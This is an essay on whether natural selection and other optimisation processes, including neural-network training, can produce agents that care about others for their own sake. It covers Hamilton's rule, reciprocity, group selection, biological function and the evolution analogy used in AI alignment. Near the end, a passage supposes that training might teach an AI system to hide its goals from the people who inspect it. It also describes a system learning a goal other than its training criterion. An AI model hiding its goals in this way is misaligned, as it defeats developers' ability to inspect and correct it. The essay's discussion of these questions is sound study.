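# Can natural selection and other optimisation processes produce agents that care about others for their own sake?

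## What the question asks and how helping evolves

Altruism is concern for the good of others, or behaviour that serves their good to one's own disadvantage. It has been a problem for evolutionary theory since Charles Darwin, because natural selection keeps traits that leave more copies of themselves, and an animal that reduces its own chances of reproducing to help another would seem to leave fewer. Yet people constantly help one another, and they appear to care about others for their own sake. Biologists, philosophers and economists disagree about whether this concern is real and, if it is, how selection could have produced it. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to give artificial systems the goals that people intend, have more recently joined the debate, since training a neural network also shapes an agent by keeping what scores well.

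When a parent jumps into a river and pulls out a drowning child, we can ask how the rescue affects the parent's fitness (the number of offspring the parent can expect to leave), what the parent wanted at the moment of jumping, and why parents want such things in the first place. The first question is about reproduction, the second about psychology and the third about history, and answering one does not settle the others.

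### Two senses of altruism

Biologists define altruism by its effects on fitness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* counts behaviour as altruistic when it increases the expected number of offspring of others and reduces the actor's own, whatever the actor intends. Sterile worker ants spend their lives tending the queen and her larvae and leave no offspring, so they are as altruistic as an organism can be in this sense, although an ant presumably intends nothing.

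The parent at the river is a doubtful case of biological altruism, because a rescued child who grows up counts towards the parent's own reproductive success. A strong swimmer who saves an only child from a slow river has probably gained fitness, while a parent who drowns in the attempt and leaves four small children behind has probably lost it. If an unrelated young neighbour jumps in instead, the act is biological altruism under almost any conditions, because the neighbour bears the risk and someone else's reproductive success increases.

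The rescuer's motive is a separate question. Philosophers distinguish two kinds of desire. A desire is instrumental when a person wants something only because they believe it will lead to something else they want, as most people want a train ticket only for the journey. A desire is ultimate when the person wants the thing for its own sake. (Biologists also call a trait's evolutionary explanation its "ultimate cause", which is a different idea.) Psychological altruism is having an ultimate desire for another's welfare, whatever its effect on one's fitness. The parent has such a desire if their wish for the child to live does not depend on any further wish. If the parent wants the child alive only to escape grief or the onlookers' contempt, the desire for the child's safety is instrumental and the ultimate desire is about the parent. A parent can jump with both an ultimate and an instrumental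 desire for the child's safety.

Psychological egoism is the claim that all ultimate desires concern oneself. According to its hedonist version, people want nothing for its own sake except their own pleasure and freedom from pain. An egoist can accept every observation about how much people help one another, but denies that anyone has other-regarding values, meaning ultimate desires whose object is the welfare or wishes of someone else. Some egoists have looked to evolutionary theory for support.

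Neither kind of altruism implies the other, as the philosopher Elliott Sober argued in the 1990s. Worker ants have the biological kind without the psychological. Darwin observed in 1871 that a man ready to die for his comrades would often leave no offspring. If such a man cared only for glory, his death would still lower his fitness and raise theirs. Conversely, a retired nurse who sits up with a dying stranger may want only the stranger's comfort, and neither person's fitness changes. Couples who adopt instead of having children of their own lower their fitness, usually while helping an unrelated child, and can expect little in return. If they also want the child to flourish for the child's own sake, they are altruists in both senses.

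### What selection keeps and what agents want

An optimisation process is any process that repeatedly keeps the variants that score higher on some criterion. In natural selection, the variants are heritable differences between organisms, and the criterion is fitness. This explains, in outline, why parents want their children to live. Ancestors disposed to protect their children left more descendants than ancestors who weren't, so the disposition spread.

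The criterion by which selection shaped parents is different from what parents want, so it doesn't follow that they want descendants or copies of their genes. People eat sweet and fatty food because it tastes good. The liking spread because such food supplied scarce calories, and it persists in places where calories are plentiful and the extra ones do harm. People also use contraception, deliberately preventing the reproduction that selection favours, and most feel no conflict about it, because they want sex, intimacy, or a family of a certain size. Few parents would take a drug that replaced their affection for their children with an efficient plan for producing grandchildren, whereas a creature whose goal was fitness would take it.

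Since the late 1980s evolutionary psychologists, following Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, have therefore described people as carrying out adaptations rather than pursuing fitness as an overall aim. People have many particular dispositions, each of which helped with some part of survival or reproduction. An agent often has a proxy goal, something that was correlated with the selection criterion while the process was shaping the agent, but the correlation can fail. Many birds, for example, care for whatever young are in their nest. These are usually their own, but cuckoos exploit the habit by laying eggs in other birds' nests. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) gives the usual formula among biologists, that selection leads organisms to appear *as if* someone had designed them to maximise their fitness. The "as if" leaves open what goes on inside the organism.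 Even where dispositions differ from an aim of fitness, they exist because they served fitness well enough under the conditions in which they spread.

The same gap exists for artificial neural networks. A network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. Gradient descent trains a network by measuring its error on some examples, working out which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the error, moving all the parameters a small step in those directions, and repeating. This is an optimisation process, even without a population or offspring, because it keeps changes that improve the score. Its selection criterion is low error or, in some forms of training, high reward.

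That criterion is part of the training procedure, and the network need not represent it as a goal. If a program is trained to leave mazes in which every exit is a green door, parameters that steer towards exits get the same score as parameters that steer towards green doors, so the score alone cannot determine which the program learns. Testing it in a maze with a red exit and a green cupboard would show the difference. This gap between the criterion and the learned behaviour exists whether or not the program *wants* anything.

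### How costly helping can spread

Vervet monkeys call out when they see a predator, even though calling draws attention to the caller. A monkey that kept quiet would hear the others' warnings without taking that risk, so selection ought to have eliminated the callers.

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) sets out the general difficulty. Helping lowers the helper's fitness by a cost *c* and raises another individual's fitness by a benefit *b*. If all *N* members of a population are equally likely to meet one another, a non-helper's fitness exceeds a helper's by *c* + *b*/(*N* − 1), because the non-helper avoids the cost and, since helpers can't help themselves, has one more potential benefactor. With a cost of 1, a benefit of 3 and 100 individuals, the difference is 1.03 however many helpers there are. The helpers gradually disappear, and average fitness falls from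 2 units above the baseline when everybody helps to the baseline when nobody does.

Helping of this kind needs some special circumstance if it is to last, and kinship is the best established. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that the sum comes out differently when the beneficiaries are relatives. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, explains the idea with a case close to the one at the river: if an individual saves the life of a close relative, the genes behind the rescue may also be in the relative's genome, and can spread from there. How likely this is depends on relatedness, *r*, which in the simplest version of the theory is the probability that two individuals share a given gene because both inherited it from a common ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings and for parent and child, 1/4 for grandparent and grandchild, and 1/8 for full cousins. Hamilton's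 rule is that helping spreads when

*r* × *b* > *c*

Take again a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3. For a sibling, 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds 1, so a gene for giving this help spreads. For a cousin, 1/8 × 3 = 0.375, so the gene dies out; the benefit would have to be more than 8 for it to spread. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane anticipated the rule when he remarked that he would jump into the river for two brothers or eight cousins. At those numbers, he could expect to save as many copies of a gene as he would lose.

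Animals don't have to do this sum, or even recognise their relatives. If relatives tend to live close together, a disposition to help whoever is nearby is enough. The prediction that help goes mostly to kin is well supported. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites bird species in which "helpers" at the nest assist related breeding pairs much more often than unrelated ones, and Japanese macaques that mostly defend close kin.

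Biologists still argue about how widely Hamilton's rule applies. Birch and Okasha (2015) distinguish a general version that is always true, an approximate one that assumes weak selection, and a special one that needs further restrictive assumptions. van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, builds a set of nested rules to cover the many ways an individual's fitness can depend on its own and others' social behaviour.

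Another dispute concerns inclusive fitness, Hamilton's measure of how an individual affects the transmission of its genes. It is calculated by taking the individual's own offspring, removing the effects of any unusual help or harm from its neighbours, and adding the individual's effects on those neighbours' offspring, weighted by relatedness. Some biologists have recently proposed leaving the help received in the total. Wild and West reply that crediting a helper with both the help it gives and the help it receives counts some offspring twice and overestimates the advantage of helping. The dispute is about how to count offspring, and neither formula includes the helper's motives.

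Kinship cannot explain help between unrelated animals. For these cases Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that it may pay to help another if the favour is likely to come back. Suppose two individuals meet repeatedly, and after each meeting there is a probability *w* that they will meet again. One simple strategy is tit-for-tat: help at the first meeting, then do whatever the partner did last time. Two such players gain *b* − *c* at every meeting, and the expected number of meetings is 1/(1 − *w*), so each can expect (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) in all. A player who never helps takes *b* from a tit-for-tat partner once and gets nothing afterwards. Helping does better when the first amount exceeds the second, which simplifies to

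*w* > *c*/*b*

If helping has a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, reciprocating does better than cheating only when the chance of another meeting is above one third. If the chance is one half, the reciprocator expects 4 units and the cheat 3.

The mechanism also requires that individuals recognise one another and remember how others behaved, which may be why there are few clear examples in other species. Vampire bats are a likely example. A bat dies if it goes without food for more than a couple of days, and bats that have fed regurgitate blood for hungry members of their group, more readily for those that recently shared with them. People extend the principle to strangers through reputation. Nowak's corresponding condition is that the probability of knowing someone's reputation must exceed *c*/*b*.

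Strictly, reciprocal help of this sort is not biological altruism, although it is still called "reciprocal altruism". Helping reduces an animal's fitness in the short term but increases it over a lifetime, so an animal that refused to take part would leave fewer offspring.

### Groups of helpers

Darwin suggested that a tribe whose members were always ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat other tribes. Many mid-twentieth-century biologists assumed that selection worked for the good of the group. In the 1960s, George Williams and John Maynard Smith persuaded most of their colleagues that group selection was weak, because free-riders out-reproduce the helpers in their group, so a single selfish mutant can start the ruin of a group of altruists.

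Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson revived the idea in their book *Unto Others* (1998). *The Evolution of Altruism* (Gildenhuys 2003) reproduces their central example, which is simple arithmetic, to dispute their interpretation of it. In the example, there are two groups of 100, one with 20% altruists and one with 80%. Everyone has a base fitness of 10 offspring. Each altruist gives up 1 to provide a benefit of 5 to another member of its group.

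| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members at the start | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Share of altruists at the start | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Offspring per altruist | 9.96 | 12.99 | 12.38 |
| Offspring per non-altruist | 11.01 | 14.04 | 11.62 |
| Members afterwards | 1,080 | 1,320 | 2,400 |
| Share of altruists afterwards | 18.4% | 78.7% | 51.6% |

An altruist in the first group has 19 fellow altruists among its 99 companions, so it can expect 5 × 19/99, or 0.96, in help, and ends with 10 − 1 + 0.96 = 9.96. A non-altruist in the same group has 20 altruists who might help it and gives up nothing, so it ends with 10 + 5 × 20/99 = 11.01. Its lead of 1.05 equals *c* + *b*/(*N* − 1), as in the well-mixed population, and is the same in the second group. The altruists' share therefore falls within each group. Their share of the whole population rises, from 50% to about 51.6%,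 because the group with many altruists grows more and most of the altruists are in it.

If the two groups stayed apart, altruists would keep declining in each until none remained. In Sober and Wilson's model, the groups periodically merge into one population and new groups form, which must again differ in their proportions of altruists for altruism to keep gaining. Sober and Wilson describe selection within groups as a force against altruism and selection between groups as an opposing force for it. Gildenhuys objects that the calculation includes no value for "group fitness". Only individuals reproduce, and the groups never produce offspring groups. On his reading, a gene for altruism helps other carriers of the gene when its carrier is among altruists, but puts its carrier at a disadvantage among non-altruists.

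On his reading, the example follows Hamilton's rule, except that relatedness is replaced by the difference between the share of altruists among an altruist's companions and the share among a non-altruist's. Across the whole population, those shares are about 68% and 32%. The difference is about 0.35, and multiplying it by the benefit of 5 gives roughly 1.77, which is more than the cost of 1.

Assortment is the usual word for this tendency of helpers to interact with other helpers more often than they would by chance. Hamilton saw by 1975 that it was essential to the evolution of altruism. In a passage that Skyrms (2002) quotes, he wrote that it makes no difference whether altruists settle together because they are related, because they recognise one another, or because some gene affects both their altruism and their choice of habitat.

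How much assortment altruism needs to evolve depends on the payoffs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two altruists who meet get 11 each, two selfish individuals get 5 each, and in a mixed pair the altruist gets nothing and the selfish partner gets 20. If half the population are altruists and pairs form at random, altruists average 5.5 and selfish individuals average 12.5. Altruists do better only when each type meets its own kind more than about 77% of the time.

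Kramer and Meunier (2016) report in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* that assortment is one reason most biologists consider the kin and group accounts equivalent. The other reason is that both accounts can start from the Price equation, which expresses the change in a heritable trait from one generation to the next as the covariance between the trait and fitness. The kin account divides that change into effects on the actor's own fitness and effects that come through relatives. The group account divides the same total into differences within groups and differences between them.

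The equivalence has limits. Kramer and Meunier note that this division covers only cases in which a group's fitness is the average fitness of its members, and leaves out those in which whole groups produce new groups. They add that the number of dissenters has grown. One dissenting work, *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (2010), reserves the term "kin selection" for help that depends on recognising kin, which makes it a different mechanism from competition between groups.

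### Where the motive comes in

Whichever way one divides the total, its terms are costs, benefits, relatedness, the chance of another meeting and the make-up of groups. Psychological words in this literature refer to patterns of behaviour. When Nowak writes that natural selection can promote forgiveness, he means that a strategy which sometimes cooperates after a defection can outdo strict tit-for-tat when players make mistakes. A person who followed that strategy might do so out of affection, calculation or habit. The standard models of kin selection, reciprocity and group selection do not include preferences, though theorists have also built models in which preferences evolve.

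Suppose three parents are standing on the river bank. One wants the child to live and has no further motive. Another dreads the grief of losing the child, and the third jumps in without thinking. If they jump equally often and swim equally well, they have the same expected number of offspring, so none of the three mechanisms favours one parent over the others.

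## What it means to say that selection aims at something

The standard models of how helping evolves contain no motives, but biologists who explain them talk about motives all the time. They say that a female rat kills her malformed pups because she doesn't want to waste resources on them, that genes are selfish, that eyes are designed for seeing, and that selection wants parents to protect their young. They all know that selection doesn't plan ahead and that mutations occur whether or not they would be useful.

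Phrases such as "selection aims at something" either stand for facts that we could state in other words or are only rhetorical, in which case nothing about human desires follows from them.

Philosophers call explanation by purposes teleology, and scientists have long distrusted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) repeats the biologist Ernst Mayr's list of reasons: such explanations seem to require a special life-force, to imply that the future causes the past, to compete with mechanical explanations, and to attribute minds to things that have none. For example, if eyes exist in order to see, their existence seems to depend on something that happens only once they exist. Before Darwin, William Paley could answer that the Creator had sight in mind before making eyes. Darwin's theory did not require a Creator's plan, but biologists kept the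 vocabulary of purpose. Mayr's *Teleological and teleonomic, a new analysis* (1974) reports that many of them insisted something important would be lost without it.

The heart is the usual test case for accounts of what selection aims at. It pumps blood and makes a noise with every beat, yet everyone agrees that it is for pumping blood and not for making noise. An account of biological purpose should explain why without appealing to anyone's intentions.

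### What the heart is for

Colin Pittendrigh coined the word "teleonomy" in 1958 for the goal-directedness of organisms, as opposed to any supposed goal of evolution. Mayr made the term more precise. Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that, for Mayr, a process is teleonomic if it has an endpoint at which it stops and an evolved program guides it there. For example, a salmon's journey ends at its native stream, and the program that guides it consists chiefly of instructions in DNA. The program exists before the journey starts, so the endpoint does not cause the journey.

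The heart is an awkward case for Mayr's account. Circulation has no endpoint short of death, and the same genes produce both the heart's pumping and its sound, so we would need a reason to say that their instructions are for the pumping and not the sound. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that the knee reflex is also programmed, although hardly anyone would call it goal-directed. Okasha objects that the genome isn't much like a program, since genes switch on and off in response to their surroundings. He thinks Mayr's idea might be rescued by requiring that some inner state of the system represent the goal, as happens in some animal behaviour. A heart presumably contains no representation of circulation, so on this version it has no goal, and we need a different word for what it is for.

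That word is "function", and a behaviour's function can differ from its goal. The philosopher Larry Wright's example was freshwater plankton, which rise and sink each day. If an experimenter shines artificial light on them, they move to keep the light around them constant, and that is their goal in Mayr and Nagel's sense. Wright thought the function was to maintain their oxygen supply. Okasha thinks the movement more likely spread because it helped the plankton avoid predators. On either account, their response to light evolved for a reason other than keeping the light constant.

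Wright's own account, from 1973, is that a thing's function is Z if the thing is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. Hearts make sounds as well as pumping, but they are there because they pump. This is an attractive answer to the test, but as a general definition it counts too many things as functions. Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who is knocked out by gas leaking from his apparatus before he can fix the leak. The leak is still there because it knocked him out, but knocking him out isn't its function.

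Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided such cases by restricting the "because" to natural selection. On their view, a trait's function is the effect for which selection kept it, now usually called its selected effect. Ancestral animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring than those whose hearts pumped badly, and that is why there are hearts today. The function depends only on this history, so it requires no foresight. The view also allows for malfunction. A heart with a hole in it may pump hardly any blood, but its function is still to pump, because that is the effect for which selection kept hearts.

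Critics reply that William Harvey knew the heart's function in the seventeenth century, long before anyone had heard of natural selection. Millikan answers that she is defining a term in a modern theory, not analysing what people have always meant. A harder problem is that a trait can be selected for different effects at different times. Feathers may have spread because of their part in mating displays, and later because they kept animals warm or made flight possible, so it is unclear which period determines their function. Some philosophers choose the most recent period in which selection affected the trait. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christie and colleagues objected in 2022 that a trait's usefulness often depends on how common it already is, so there may be no single effect that explains why it persists. Okasha thinks this objection is weaker where such a population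 settles into a stable balance.

In *Functional Analysis*, Robert Cummins (1975) argues that philosophers had mistaken what functions explain. He says that pumping cannot explain why an animal has a heart, because an artificial pump would circulate blood just as well. Circulation shows only that something is moving the blood. He also imagines a fragment of stone that fell from a ruined ceiling and stuck upright in a mosaic, where local people have used it as a sundial for centuries. Telling the time may now be its function, but that doesn't explain why the stone is there.

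According to Cummins, a function explains what a larger system can do. The heart helps the body deliver oxygen to its tissues by pumping, and the noise it makes contributes nothing to this. But the noise does help a doctor diagnose a faulty valve, so if we take doctor and patient together as the system, the account seems to give the noise a function as well. The account also allows a functional analysis of how a part of the body contributes to disease. Cummins accepts that his account has no place for malfunction, since a heart that can't pump lacks that function.

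His argument against explaining the presence of hearts is correct about any single heart, since my heart's pumping didn't put it in my chest. But the selected-effect account is about earlier hearts, whose pumping helped their owners to have descendants with hearts, and this is ordinary forward causation. Many philosophers therefore accept both notions of function, one to explain why a trait exists and the other to explain how a body works. Someone who says that parental love is "for" protecting children could mean either. A claim about selected effects needs evidence about ancestors, while a claim about causal roles needs evidence about families now and would be true even if love had spread by accident.

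On a more dismissive view, talk of purposes is only shorthand for statistics. *Functions*, by Bigelow and Pargetter, describes eliminativists who hold that a function would have to be a present, causally active property of a structure, find no such properties, and conclude that there are no functions. In 2002 Mohan Matthen and André Ariew, among others, argued that even natural selection is a statistical trend in births and deaths rather than a force that acts on organisms. On this view, "the heart is for pumping" summarises the fact that animals whose hearts pumped better tended to have more descendants.

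The statistical view helps us avoid picturing selection as a person, but it does not distinguish the heart's pumping from its thumping. Both were correlated with having more descendants, since the animals whose hearts pumped were also the animals whose hearts thumped. Only pumping caused animals to have more descendants, and a correlation alone cannot express that difference.

### Can selection tell pumping from thumping?

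Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini used this difficulty to attack the theory of natural selection in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). If every heart that pumped also thumped, then pumping hearts and thumping hearts spread equally. The claim that selection favoured hearts *for* pumping is therefore about cases that never arose. It means that silent hearts that pumped would have spread, and noisy hearts that pumped nothing would not. A farmer who breeds animals can tell two linked traits apart by thinking about one without the other, but natural selection has no mind with which to do this. General laws about which traits succeed might distinguish the traits instead, but Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini argued that no such laws exist, because whether a trait helps depends on the rest of the organism and on its environment. They concluded that there is no fact about which of two linked traits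 selection favoured, and that explanations which rely on such facts are empty.

A child's toy that Elliott Sober described in 1984 suggests a reply. The toy contains balls of several sizes, and all balls of the same size have the same colour. When a child shakes it, the smallest balls, which are green, fall through holes to the bottom. This is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness, because the balls get through the holes due to their size. They would still fall if we painted them red. The distinction holds even though the toy has no mind and there are no laws of nature about it. Ned Block and Philip Kitcher similarly argued against the book in 2010 that two properties can always occur together even though only one of them makes the causal difference.

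This seems right to me as a matter of ordinary causal reasoning.

Selection favoured the heart for pumping blood rather than for making a sound, because an animal would live and breed as before if a surgeon muffled its heartbeat but would die if the surgeon stopped its blood flow. Some pairs of properties are harder to separate. When a frog snaps at small dark moving things in a pond where nearly all of them are flies, catching flies and catching small dark things are both part of the causal explanation, and there may be no single answer to which of them selection favoured. Philosophers disagree about what this implies for the content of evolved desires. The indeterminacy doesn't matter for the theory of selection, because the explanation of why the snapping spread is the same under either description.

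Sober's distinction also applies to the motives of the parents on the river bank. If swapping one motive for another would never have changed what parents did or how many descendants they left, then there was selection of whichever motive they happened to have, but no selection for it.

### Organisms as agents

Traits have functions, but when we say what an animal wants, we are talking about the whole animal. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha asks when biologists are entitled to move from talking about functions to talking about wants. He distinguishes treating an evolved organism as an agent with a goal from treating natural selection itself as an agent. A biologist who says that a cactus grows spines to protect itself is treating the cactus as an agent, while one who says that Mother Nature chose spines for the cactus is treating natural selection as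 an agent.

Neither description is literally true of a cactus, but Okasha thinks the one about the organism can correspond to something real. This requires what he calls unity of purpose, which means that the organism's traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal, its fitness. A swallow's wings, sense of direction and appetite all evolved this way, so we can treat them as means to one end and predict how they will fit together, which we couldn't do from a list of their separate functions.

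Conflict among genes violates the condition. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a variant X chromosome with genes that disrupt the production of sperm carrying a Y, so they make far fewer viable sperm than normal males. The trait spread because it benefits the X chromosome, which gets into all the remaining sperm instead of half of them. The male's courtship evolved because it increased the number of his offspring, but the loss of sperm reduces that number. The sperm destruction therefore can't be explained as something the fly does to achieve a goal of his own.

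Parasites can have a similar effect. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it and so complete the parasite's life cycle. Okasha also imagines a gene in mice that makes a mother kill any pups that lack a copy of it. The gene could spread, at least until genes elsewhere in the genome evolved to suppress it, but what the mother "wants" couldn't explain the killing, since it leaves her with fewer surviving offspring. Such conflicts fairly rarely have effects because organisms have evolved ways to suppress them, such as the usually fair division of chromosomes between sperm or eggs. We can therefore mostly treat an animal as one agent.

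In his review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Robert Wilson questions how strict the condition is. If a single trait with another origin destroys unity of purpose, probably no organism has it, since some genetic conflict occurs in many species. If unity comes in degrees, the condition doesn't determine exactly when to switch from talking about the organism to talking about its genes. In some flowering plants, for example, genes in the mitochondria make the plant male-sterile. Okasha treats the sterility as a goal of those genes, not of the plant, but Wilson replies that one could equally say that the plant "tolerates" it. He also points out that we attribute goals to ordinary humans even though they are far from unified. Wilson's objection weakens the condition as a test, but the fly shows that we still need to be careful when attributing goals to an organism.

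Even where it works to talk of goals, the goal is a biological function. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and a biologist may say that they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha thinks that a bee's nervous system is too simple, and its behaviour too rigid, for it to want this. The biologist has explained why egg-eating evolved, and the explanation would be the same if bees had rich mental lives.

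Gardner (2019) defends the practice because it helps biologists think. People are good at reasoning about agents, and logical problems that defeat most people become easy when recast in terms of agents with goals. A biologist who thinks about what an animal would "want" may therefore notice an effect that is present but not obvious in the equations for gene frequencies. This is a good reason to use the language when looking for hypotheses, but it doesn't show that the hypotheses are true or support claims about what the animal feels.

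Okasha is more suspicious of treating selection itself as an agent, which he thinks often leads to confusion. An agent that aimed at fit organisms would at least avoid making them less fit, but selection regularly makes them less fit. In Nowak's well-mixed population, for example, average fitness falls as selection removes the helpers, because the fitter variant spreads at every step, whatever the effect on the population's average.

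### Grafen's attempt at a proof

Since the late 1990s, the biologist Alan Grafen's "formal Darwinism project" has tried to give a mathematical basis to the common claim that selection leads organisms to act as if they were maximising their inclusive fitness. Grafen proves links between the Price equation, which describes how gene frequencies change, and an optimisation problem of the kind economists use, with an agent, a set of possible actions, and a quantity to maximise.

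In simplified form, the links are these:

- If every organism does as well as it could, selection is not expected to change gene frequencies, and no available alternative would spread.
- If all fall short to the same extent, selection is again not expected to change gene frequencies, but some alternative would spread if it appeared.
- If organisms differ in how well they do, the expected change in each gene's frequency equals its covariance with success.
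- If selection is not expected to change gene frequencies and no alternative would spread, every organism does as well as it could.

Grafen extended the scheme from an organism's own offspring to inclusive fitness, assuming that the effects of social behaviour are additive. The links define what it means for selection and optimisation to correspond, without attributing a purpose to anything.

The main objection to Grafen's links is that they do not show that a population will reach the optimum or stay there. Sickle-cell disease is the standard example. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have some protection against malaria, while people with two copies are seriously ill. Suppose fitness is 1 with one copy, 0.9 with none and 0.2 with two. Selection then holds the gene at a frequency of one in nine, so only about 20% of newborns have the best combination, while about 79% have no copy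 and about 1% have two. Parents with one copy each cannot reliably pass on the combination, because each child inherits one of each parent's two versions of the gene at random. The population can stay in this state indefinitely without contradicting any of Grafen's links. A variant that always passed on the best combination would spread, but only if it arose.

Okasha concludes, in the book that Wilson reviews, that no theoretical argument justifies the general claim that natural selection maximises fitness. Models that reach that result make assumptions that do not always hold, so we have to study a particular trait to find out whether it is close to the best available. Even if Grafen had succeeded completely, his result would have been about what organisms do, not what they want, because an animal could act exactly as if it were maximising inclusive fitness while wanting only food, warmth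 and the company of its young.

### What evolution tried to do

Writers on AI alignment often describe evolution as a designer that tried to make people maximise fitness and failed, leaving humans misaligned with it. They intend the comparison to show what may happen when developers train an artificial system. *Concepts of Agency in Biology (Okasha, 2023)*, a summary written for alignment researchers, points out that biologists who treat things as agents usually mean organisms, and sometimes genes or groups, but not typically the evolutionary process. The alignment argument therefore relies on the use of the agent metaphor that Okasha trusts least, though much of the argument can be restated without the metaphor.

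"Evolution tried to make us maximise fitness" can be restated as "variants that raised our ancestors' fitness, in the conditions they lived in, tended to spread." The restatement still supports the inference that people will have proxy goals, such as a liking for sweet food, but not the inference that selection was working towards people who want fitness and stopped short. The word "tried" suggests that such people were available to be selected. But selection acts only on the variants that exist, and these may never have included an ancestor with a general desire for descendants and the knowledge to pursue it.

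There is also no fact about exactly what the target of selection was. If people could have children without genomes, whose minds ran on machines, many parents would probably love them as much as any others. Whether this would count as evolutionary success depends on whether the target was descendants or copies of DNA, and evolution has no intentions that could settle which it was. Biologists can choose a measure of fitness that suits their problem, as the dispute over how to count inclusive fitness shows, but choosing a measure doesn't establish what evolution was aiming at.

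When people say that evolution failed, they usually have contraception in mind. Stated without reference to purpose, the claim is that many people knowingly have fewer children than they could. This example is enough to show that a process that keeps variants by their score can produce agents that understand the score and don't care about it. It doesn't show how likely that is elsewhere, and calling the result a failure adds no evidence. The opposite claim, that evolution succeeded because there are now billions of people, has the same fault. Both claims judge a fact about human numbers or habits against an aim that nobody had. The same is true of the claim that evolution succeeded in making people care about one another, because people value caring and chose it as the aim after seeing the result.

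"Humans are misaligned with evolution" is the least helpful of the three. In AI alignment, a system is misaligned when its goals differ from what people intended. Evolution intended nothing, so the phrase can only mean that people do not have fitness as their overall aim. Developers of an artificial system do have intentions, which they try to express in a selection criterion, such as a reward for answers that human raters prefer. Training can go wrong because the criterion expresses those intentions poorly, or because the system learns a goal other than the criterion. Human evolution offers evidence only about the second problem, because there was no intention for fitness to express.

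Developers can also notice a problem and change the criterion or the examples, whereas natural selection involves no such review or revision. This difference might make training safer than evolution, or it might only teach a system to hide its goals from the people who inspect it. Neither conclusion follows from human evolution, because no one was inspecting humans as they evolved.

### From selfish genes to selfish people

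Richard Dawkins called genes selfish in 1976 because the genes that exist are the ones whose effects helped their copies replace the alternatives. He said at the outset that he was defining selfishness by effects on survival, not by motives. Without the language of purpose, "our genes are selfish" means that a gene's past effects on its own spread help explain why we carry it. Readers have often inferred that people are selfish too.

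Selfish genes do not imply that organisms behave selfishly, even in the biological sense, as Hamilton's rule shows for help between relatives. A trait that raises its carrier's own fitness also need not work through a selfish desire. Inferring such a desire changes the meaning of "selfish" from an act's effect on reproduction to what a person ultimately wants. A parent who cares only about the child's welfare may leave more surviving children as a result, and the genes behind that care are as selfish as any others.

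Rosas (2007), in *Beyond the Sociobiological Dilemma*, finds the same mistake in biologists who believed that human kindness is real. Dawkins urged people to "rebel against the tyranny of selfish replicators", and George Williams asked how a process that maximises selfishness could produce an organism capable of charity towards strangers. Rosas argues that we would need to rebel only if biological selfishness naturally led to psychological selfishness and nothing else. Other biologists, such as Richard Alexander, made the same assumption but concluded that morality must be a form of self-interest because selection produced it. Both sides overlooked the possibility that concern for others might itself increase a person's fitness.

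To argue that people are selfish underneath, someone would still need evidence about their desires, or a reason to think that selfish desires did better than kind ones among our ancestors. Selfish genes aren't enough, because a gene can be selfish and still harm the animal that carries it. For example, some male flies have a variant X chromosome with a gene about as selfish as any that biologists know of, and it works by killing the fly's own sperm.

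## The view that evolved creatures are selfish underneath

Several biologists of the 1970s and 1980s thought that evolutionary theory gives a reason to doubt human kindness. In *The Economy of Nature and the Evolution of Sex* (1974), Michael Ghiselin wrote, "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed." He argued that an organism helps others when this is in its own interest or when it has no alternative. If it has a full chance to act in its own interest, he wrote, only expediency will keep it from maiming or murdering its brother, mate, parent or child. *The evolution of morality*, a chapter of the book *What Makes Us Moral?*, uses the passage as its epigraph.

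In *Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective*, Williams (1988) called natural selection "a process for maximizing short-sighted selfishness" and collected examples from animal behaviour. A male langur monkey that takes over a group of females tries to kill their unweaned infants, because a mother who stops nursing soon becomes fertile again. One observer recorded hundreds of attacks by a black eagle chick on its smaller nest-mate over three days, until the smaller chick died. According to Williams, a biologist who sees one animal benefit another now assumes that the second is manipulating the first, or that the first is being subtly selfish by helping its relatives or earning a return.

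In *The Biology of Moral Systems*, Alexander (1987) applied the same reasoning to human morality. He wrote that there is "not a shred of evidence" for the nearly universal belief that people sometimes help others at a net loss to themselves. He measured loss by its effect on reproduction. He explained help that seems to leave the helper worse off by indirect reciprocity, in which someone other than the person helped provides the return. Onlookers may decide that the helper would make a good partner, the group may award money or a medal, or the group may prosper and the helper's descendants with it. Someone may even lose on purpose in a small exchange to attract a bigger one, which Alexander called "social hustling". He listed rules that he thought people tend to follow: give to relatives when the genetic return is large enough, give to anyone likely to give back more, give when refusing would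 do more harm to the giver than giving, give when it would impress enough of the right people, and "In all other situations do not give."

People who follow such rules do better if nobody knows it. Alexander, building on Robert Trivers's work on self-deception, described how this concealment might have evolved. Once some people can be induced to help others at a loss to themselves, people benefit from seeming altruistic. Others then become better at detecting pretence, especially deliberate lies. The most convincing pretenders are therefore people whose selfish motives have become unconscious and who sincerely believe they are kind. If this is right, a successful egoist would feel the same when helping as most people do.

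There are three separate arguments for this view. The first is an inference from what benefits people's genes to what people want. The second is based on the role of pleasure and pain in guiding behaviour, and the third on what happens to animals that help indiscriminately.

### From the gene's interest to the person's motive

Alexander describes societies as collections of individuals "seeking their own self-interests", and adds that, in historical terms, people can realise those interests only through reproduction. This repeats the inference from selfish genes to selfish people. A mother who dies saving three of her children may have served her reproductive interests without seeking anything for herself.

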